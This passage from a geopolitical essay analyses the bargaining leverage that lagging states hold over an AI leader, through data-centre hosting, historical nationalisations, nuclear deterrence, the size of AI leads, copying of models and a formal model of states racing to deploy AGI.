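A host without the weights could still try to use the chips. Nvidia's basic software is easy to obtain, so skilled engineers could probably wipe ordinary Nvidia servers and run open-weight models on them. Google's and Amazon's own hardware would be harder to take over, because it depends on software and security chips that only those companies control. Parts would also fail, and a host without spares would have to strip some servers to repair others. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults.

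Two other tools are less mature. One is a location check, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away, since the signal has to go there and back. Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025. The check could reveal that a host had moved the chips to another country, but not that it had seized the data centre, because the chips would still be in the same place.

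Owners can already switch off their servers over a network, but a host can prevent this by disconnecting the network. Researchers have proposed chips that would help the owner more, because they would stop working without a fresh digital licence every few weeks. A host that cut the connection could then use the chips only until the licence expired. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch, and argued against adding one because hackers might learn to use it.

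Even if all these tools worked perfectly, the host could turn off the electricity. The tools would stop it from getting the models or using the chips, but the leader would still lose the computing power.

### Iran in 1951 and Suez in 1956

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how bargaining power shifts to the host country after a foreign company builds a mine or an oilfield. Before investing, the company can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the host can raise taxes or seize it. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", because the original deal goes out of date.

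Iran tried to use this power in 1951, when it nationalised a British company's oilfields and its refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The British engineers left. Britain organised a boycott and kept tankers away, while other companies pumped more oil in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's output fell by more than 90%. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, and the following year a group of foreign companies took over running the industry. Iran did get half the profits, better than its old terms.

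Egypt did better when it nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Many Europeans expected traffic to stop when the company's foreign pilots walked out in September, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but American pressure made them withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and compensated the shareholders.

In both cases the foreign owner had already sunk its investment. Egypt succeeded partly because it could run the canal itself and ships had no other short route between Europe and Asia. Iran had neither advantage, since it had no tanker fleet and its customers could buy oil elsewhere. A foreign data centre is more like Iran's Abadan refinery than the canal, because the host would struggle to run it at full capacity and the owner can move much of the work to other sites.

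Iran could wait because its oil stayed in the ground, and by the 1970s producing countries had more engineers and much better terms. AI chips lose their value much faster. If the leader's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a seized site that began with 2% of it would have only 0.3% two years later. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found that Vernon's pattern was a poor fit for manufacturing with fast-changing technology, and AI hardware changes faster than almost any other equipment.

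In the Gulf, the host has also funded much of the long-lasting infrastructure. Two Emirati state companies are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, to supply 1 GW around the clock, and one of them is helping to build a $980 million gas plant specifically for data centres. These plants should last for decades, but the chips will need replacing within several years. If the United States stopped sending new chips, the UAE might not have the customers it built the power stations for. The host's bargaining position may therefore weaken over time.

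### A loss measured in days

When the leader's computing power is growing quickly, the damage from losing a data centre is best measured as a delay. If computing power multiplies by g each year and the leader loses a fraction f of it, getting back to where it was takes

ln(1/(1 − f)) ÷ ln g

years, provided new chips keep arriving.

| Share of computing power lost | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 1.3-fold growth |
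|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5% (the first part of Stargate UAE) | 6 days | 3 weeks |
| 5% | 20 days | 2.3 months |
| 15% (perhaps all foreign hosts together) | 2.1 months | 7.4 months |
| 30% | 4.7 months | 16 months |

In the earlier sabotage example, a six-month interruption cost the leader 30, or 5 a month. At that rate, losing 5% of its capacity would cost it a little over 3, so a host with that share could not protect a promise that cost the leader 10 to keep, even if the host was certain to act. If the leader had 30% of its capacity in one country, losing it would cost about 23, and the leader would keep the promise if it saw at least a 43% chance of that loss. A small country may not need to host so much. If the share it was promised cost the leader only 1, a host with 5% of the capacity could protect that promise with a 30% chance of acting.

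The table understates the harm if the leader is short of electricity at home, because new chips are useless without power. Suppose the leader planned to put a fifth of each year's new capacity in one region, but the region refused to connect it and the leader could not install the chips elsewhere. The leader's capacity would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and after two years it would be 77% of what the leader had planned. EnterpriseAM reports that the Middle East has about 1 GW of data centres, with another 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned. A Gulf host's strongest threat may therefore be to refuse future sites. It could make that threat without seizing anything, but the leader would have time to build power stations at home.

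### What the host would lose

If the UAE seized the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, it would presumably lose the other 800 MW and its supply of new chips. Its own economy would suffer too, because the finished gigawatt will, according to Oracle's chairman, be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. Other foreign investors might also leave.

The UAE also has assets in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Emirati company Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State. Shares in American AI companies can give the UAE some of the gains from AI, but American courts would decide whether it kept them. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and so lost much of its ability to threaten to change partners.

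The UAE's greatest weakness is probably its reliance on the United States for defence. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the project as a possible target. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the United States linked easier access to chips to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner. The UAE is unlikely to seize American property while it needs American help to shoot down Iranian missiles. European hosts such as Ireland face less immediate danger, but many also rely on the United States for security.

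Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees more strength in the Gulf's position. He told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and he finds it hard to imagine a complete reversal of American policy. He may be right while the United States needs the sites, but the lock-in protects the Gulf only as long as a break would be inconvenient. An AI leader with enough electricity at home could let its foreign sites age and not replace them.

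If China led, hosting American-owned machines would give Gulf states no leverage over it. Saudi Arabia might have a little leverage, because Huawei has run a cloud service there since 2023. The Emirati AI company G42 has sold its interests in Huawei.

### Data embassies

A leader worried about seizure can ask the host to give up some of its legal powers in advance, for example through a data embassy, where a state keeps its servers in another country but under its own laws. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, according to EnterpriseAM, though the Emiratis have shown particular interest.

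Estonia made its agreement to have a backup in case of an attack or disaster at home. An AI leader could use the same kind of agreement to stop a host from searching its data centres, copying its models or seizing its chips through the courts. This would reduce the host's leverage, because cutting off the site would openly break a treaty and could frighten away other investors. But it might also increase that leverage, since a leader that felt safer might build more there. If an agreement raised the host's share of the leader's computing power from 1% to 5%, the delay the host could cause would rise from about four days to about 20.

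Jesse Marks, a consultant who spoke to EnterpriseAM, thinks the hard part is persuading a country to accept sensitive work on its territory that it can't see. He says whoever controls a data centre can in theory observe what runs inside it. A treaty doesn't make that physically impossible, and even with one, the leader still depends on the host's grid unless it has its own generators and fuel on the site.

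A lagging state could also use a data embassy to protect its own share. It might buy chips, put them in a third country that it trusts more than the leader, and keep the keys. The leader could not switch off the service by cancelling an account. But the leader could still refuse to sell replacement chips, and American law might apply to the existing ones wherever they were.

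## How does leverage change as the AI lead grows?

An AI leader that keeps its promises this year may have no reason to keep them in five years, when it may have better sensors, its own chip-making machines and enough data centres at home. It keeps a promise under threat only while q × C, the loss it expects the laggard to impose, is at least v, the amount it would save by breaking its word. A laggard therefore needs to know both how large q × C is and how fast it is falling.

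### How long can a laggard enforce a promise?

Suppose q × C starts at 40 and halves every year, and the promise costs the leader 10 to keep. After one year q × C is 20, and after two years it is 10. From then on the leader gains by breaking its word. If q × C halves every six months, the laggard can enforce the promise for only one year. In general, the promise lasts

h × log₂(L ÷ v)

years, where L is the starting value of q × C and h is the number of years it takes to halve. With h at one year, doubling the laggard's initial leverage to 80 makes the promise last three years instead of two. Doubling h makes it last four. A laggard may therefore do better to hide its missiles from future sensors than to build more missiles that the same sensors will find.

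The leader's growing wealth can also make its promise last longer. If it has promised a fixed sum and becomes rich enough that v halves every two years, the promise lasts four years, even though q × C still halves every year.

Leverage won't fall this smoothly. A country that hosts data centres loses it gradually as the leader builds elsewhere. A submarine force might keep nearly all of its leverage until the leader deploys a new sensor, then lose most of it in months. Fearon notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even a brilliant design for drone swarms changes nothing until factories can make the drones and armed forces have learned to use them. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same volume, expects advanced AI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries. Robots might shorten these delays, but the laggard should keep its leverage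 for some time after the leader invents the technology that will eventually remove it.

### When does acting early pay?

Powell showed that a declining state will act early if it expects power to shift far and fast enough. For example, suppose a laggard would gain 25 by acting now, after subtracting its own losses, and the leader offers it 10 now and 10 every year after that. If q × C starts at 40 and halves every year, the laggard can count on three payments (now, after one year and after two), which total 30, so it accepts. If q × C halves every six months instead, the laggard can count on only two payments, which total 20, so it rejects the deal and acts.

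Offering more at the start would solve this. An offer of 16 now and 10 next year totals 26, more than the laggard can gain by acting. But most of the gains from AI lie in the future, so the leader may not have 16 to give yet.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines a Cold War in which the United States acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union to attack first. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to adapt. The essay warns that AI could bring many such improvements at once.

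The laggard has to estimate how fast its leverage is declining, and it can easily get this wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore disagree about how the balance of power is changing. In the example above, a laggard that thinks its leverage halves every six months, when it really halves every year, would reject a deal worth 30 and start a needless conflict. A laggard that made the opposite mistake would accept 20 and later wish it had acted. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to use its weapons in a crisis.

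In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks fast competition is the danger, because developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps has a point about uncertainty, but a fast race also shortens the time in which a laggard can count on being paid. Openness would help only if it showed the laggard that its position was declining slowly, because proof of a rapid decline would give the laggard a better reason to attack.

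Acting early also makes sense only if it works. An attack that delays the leader by three months and starts a war might leave the laggard far worse off than accepting the 20. The laggard also may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans arrive first and then quickly copy their work. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

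### How large are AI leads now?

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability, and every model to top it since 2023 has been American. Over that period Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind, although DeepSeek claimed the gap was much smaller. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading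 closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, and these figures vary much more. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites an American lead of 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed the best American model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28%. Much of the variation comes from the tests. Two models that can answer nearly every question on an easy test will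 have close scores even when one is far more capable. A gap in months is more useful here, because a lagging state needs to know how long it would take to catch up.

The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware expects it to reach up to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Huawei's next AI processor will do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin. But The Decoder noted that CAISI had also described the gap as widening at a time when Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady.

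States with no leading AI companies can still download open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Russia and Pakistan could therefore use nearly up-to-date AI, as long as they had enough chips to run it and Chinese companies kept giving their models away.

Leads between companies have become shorter too. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a leader that kept its best model secret could be further ahead than outsiders realize.

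A seven-month lead is short compared with the time it would take to overcome most forms of leverage. Pimpale guessed two to four years for a submarine-detection network, and a missile shield might take a decade. At today's pace, China would have similar AI long before an American leader finished either.

### Would copying keep leads short?

A laggard can copy a leader by stealing model weights or by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Many in the industry believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, though several Chinese laboratories deny it. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

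A laggard that copies the leader's models after a fixed delay falls further behind as the leader's progress speeds up. Suppose it obtains each model seven months late. If automated research made the leader's progress ten times as fast, that delay would put the laggard almost six years behind, measured at today's pace of progress, instead of seven months. To stay as close as it is now, it would have to copy each model within three weeks.

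A leader can also make copying harder. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so the leader could prevent it by using its best systems only inside its own laboratories, though rivals might still steal them. The leader would lose sales, but those might matter little to a government that expected to win a decisive advantage.

Lagging states can also automate their AI research. American and Chinese developers all say their own models are speeding up their work, according to The Decoder. If both sides speed up equally, the gap will still be seven months, but each month will represent far more progress. If the speed-up depends on the number of chips, the United States would probably extend its lead because it has more. Leads will therefore probably stay short until AI does most AI research, and could then grow quickly even if spies remain as successful as they are today.

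### Which laggards lose their leverage first?

The times in this table are rough judgements. They assume that AI speeds up research well before it speeds up construction.

| Laggard | What weakens its leverage | How soon | What could renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if the United States leads | Better sensors and missile defences | Many years, if its AI stays close | Its own AI, more warheads, decoys |
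| Russia | The same, with little AI of its own to respond | Several years or more | Chinese chips and models, new delivery systems |
| Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea | Discovery of a few submarines, launchers or stores | Possibly all at once | Dispersal, joint patrols, a stronger ally |
| Makers of chips and chip-making machines | The leader's own machines and plants | About three to seven years after the leader starts | New products, a pact to act together |
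| Suppliers of minerals | New mines, refineries and substitutes | A few years | Low prices that keep competitors out |
| Hosts of data centres | Growth in computing power elsewhere | One or two years | Cheap electricity for new sites |

Hosts lose their leverage quickly because the leader only has to keep building at home. Nuclear states are likely to keep theirs longest, but those with small arsenals could lose it with the least warning. If China led, the United States would probably lose leverage more slowly than any other lagging state because it has so many kinds.

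*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes the United States leads and makes separate forecasts for three kinds of nuclear state. Its author thinks a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state has the AI to improve its defences. China would probably keep its deterrent. While the United States was unsure that a first strike would work, China could use its own AI to make the deterrent more secure, which would prolong that uncertainty.

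This forecast fits a seven-month gap well. It is less convincing if American research speeds up tenfold and Chinese research doesn't, since a nine-month lead would then equal more than seven years of progress at China's pace. But China could still respond with decoys and netting, which don't require advanced AI, and the United States would still have to build its new weapons.

The essay predicts that Russia will lose influence without a war. As American and Chinese factories multiplied, Russia's oil and trade would matter less, leaving nuclear weapons as its only leverage. It might eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did when it could not afford to keep up with the United States. China could prevent this by giving Russia chips and AI models.

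The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it looks. Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the collapse, which Soviet politics and nationalism also helped cause. Russia kept the nuclear arsenal and later fought wars that the United States strongly opposed. North Korea lost its Soviet aid and went through a famine in the 1990s, but its government survived. Falling far behind economically therefore doesn't reliably bring down a nuclear state. But Russia would have little to offer or withhold, so it might survive without receiving any share of AI wealth. If China rescued it, Russia would depend on China instead.

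The essay's author thinks smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to overpower or turn into vassals, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on others. This is plausible for North Korea, which relies on Chinese food and fuel, but Britain and France are richer and have powerful allies. If China led, it could not attack either country without considering what the United States would do. If the United States led, Britain and France would be safer from attack but might find it very hard to threaten an ally they depend on for security.

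### Could a leader simply outgrow everyone?

Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that a leading country might come to dominate the world without disarming or attacking anyone, because its economy could outgrow all the others combined. His argument depends on growth speeding up, which makes the same lead in time a larger lead in output. If two economies follow the same growth path seven months apart, the one ahead is about 2% larger when output doubles every 20 years, 50% larger when it doubles every year, and 128 times as large when it doubles every month.

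The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast factories can multiply. Binder estimates that output could double about once a year with existing technology. At that rate, a seven-month lead would bring a large advantage but not dominance. Growth would also slow when the leader ran short of land, energy or minerals, and the laggard could then catch up. The leader could stop the laggard from catching up by using its temporary advantage to claim resources that both needed, perhaps on the seabed or in space.

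Fearon replies, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that wealth brings less power than it once did, because even an "amazing defense industrial base" doesn't make a country much more able to take over or coerce a nuclear state like North Korea. He accepts that AI-driven weapons could help an AI leader seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

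This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but it helps a lagging state much less in collecting its share, because a leader can stop paying without coercing anyone. The leader only has to be safe from retaliation, and one that had outgrown everyone would not need the lagging state's exports, markets or data centres.

### How one form of leverage protects another

A nuclear arsenal protects a state that imposes an embargo. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it nationalised its oil industry, and foreign intelligence services helped overthrow its prime minister. If the United States were the AI leader and wanted China's rare earths, it could not easily invade China to get them. But it could impose its own embargo, which China's nuclear weapons would not prevent.

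If China led in AI, American nuclear forces would also help protect chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea when they imposed an embargo on it. The suppliers would not have that protection if they imposed an embargo on the United States.

An embargo can in turn give the laggard time to repair its nuclear deterrent. Suppose the leader needs three years to build a network that can find the laggard's submarines, and the laggard needs five years to build submarines that can hide from it. The old submarines would be exposed for two years. An embargo that delayed the network by two years would prevent this. But the leader would probably give its remaining chips to the network first and let civilian users go short, so even a damaging embargo might delay the network by only a few months. The laggard would also have to impose the embargo before it had clear evidence that the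 network worked.

Several threats together can enforce a promise by the leader that none could enforce alone. If a lagging state's nuclear weapons, exports and hosted data centres each threaten the leader with an expected loss of 4, the combined loss of 12 is enough to deter it from breaking a promise when it would gain 10 by doing so. If the leader learns to do without the exports, the expected loss falls to 8 and no longer outweighs the gain, even though the nuclear arsenal is as strong as before.

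The laggard's three sources of leverage add up only if the leader believes that the laggard would use all of them over the same broken promise. Using one can also weaken another. An embargo over a minor dispute gives the leader a reason to replace the supplier sooner, and seizing a data centre stops the leader from building more in the laggard's territory.

### Racing when the loser gets nothing

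A laggard that is only a few months behind has another option besides accepting a deal or attacking. It can try to finish first by skipping safety work. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The state that deploys it first wins a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If the AI is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each state D, including the state that waited. Deploying costs I. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

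deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose V is 20, π is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 8. Deploying first gives 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and coming second gives −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a state that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 12 than 20, so it races to deploy first.

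Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 10 to 35. Below 10, coming second is better than coming first, and above 35, deploying is worth the risk even without a rival. If the catastrophe costs 200 instead of 100, the region runs from 10 to 60, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. In Tan's model, a nuclear standoff is different because a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

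Sharing the prize can eliminate the range of prize values at which the two states race, but with the original numbers, the loser would have to receive about 42% of the prize. If it received 20%, the states would still race for prizes between about 17 and 44. Tan suggests a treaty that divides the winner's gains, but the loser would have no way to enforce it if winning brings complete dominance, as Tan assumes.

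That assumption is also the model's main weakness. Tan supposes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field, including war, but Fearon argues that a well-protected nuclear arsenal would still prevent conquest. If half of the prize of 20 is the value of remaining independent, a state whose arsenal secures its independence gets that half even if it comes second. Its expected payoff from waiting rises from −20 to −12, the same as from deploying first, so it no longer has a reason to race. It would have a reason again if better sensors made its arsenal vulnerable.

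The model also starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states can still decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the potential catastrophe is severe enough, because neither state gains by racing if the other holds back. Which model fits better depends on whether the United States and China believe they are already racing.

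Inspections could support restraint while both states are far from AGI, since each could see that the other was not about to deploy. When a state is close to AGI, they might have the opposite effect. Tan warns that a laggard might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it learned that its rival was almost ready. An inspection agreement would therefore be safer if it also gave the laggard a share it expected to receive.
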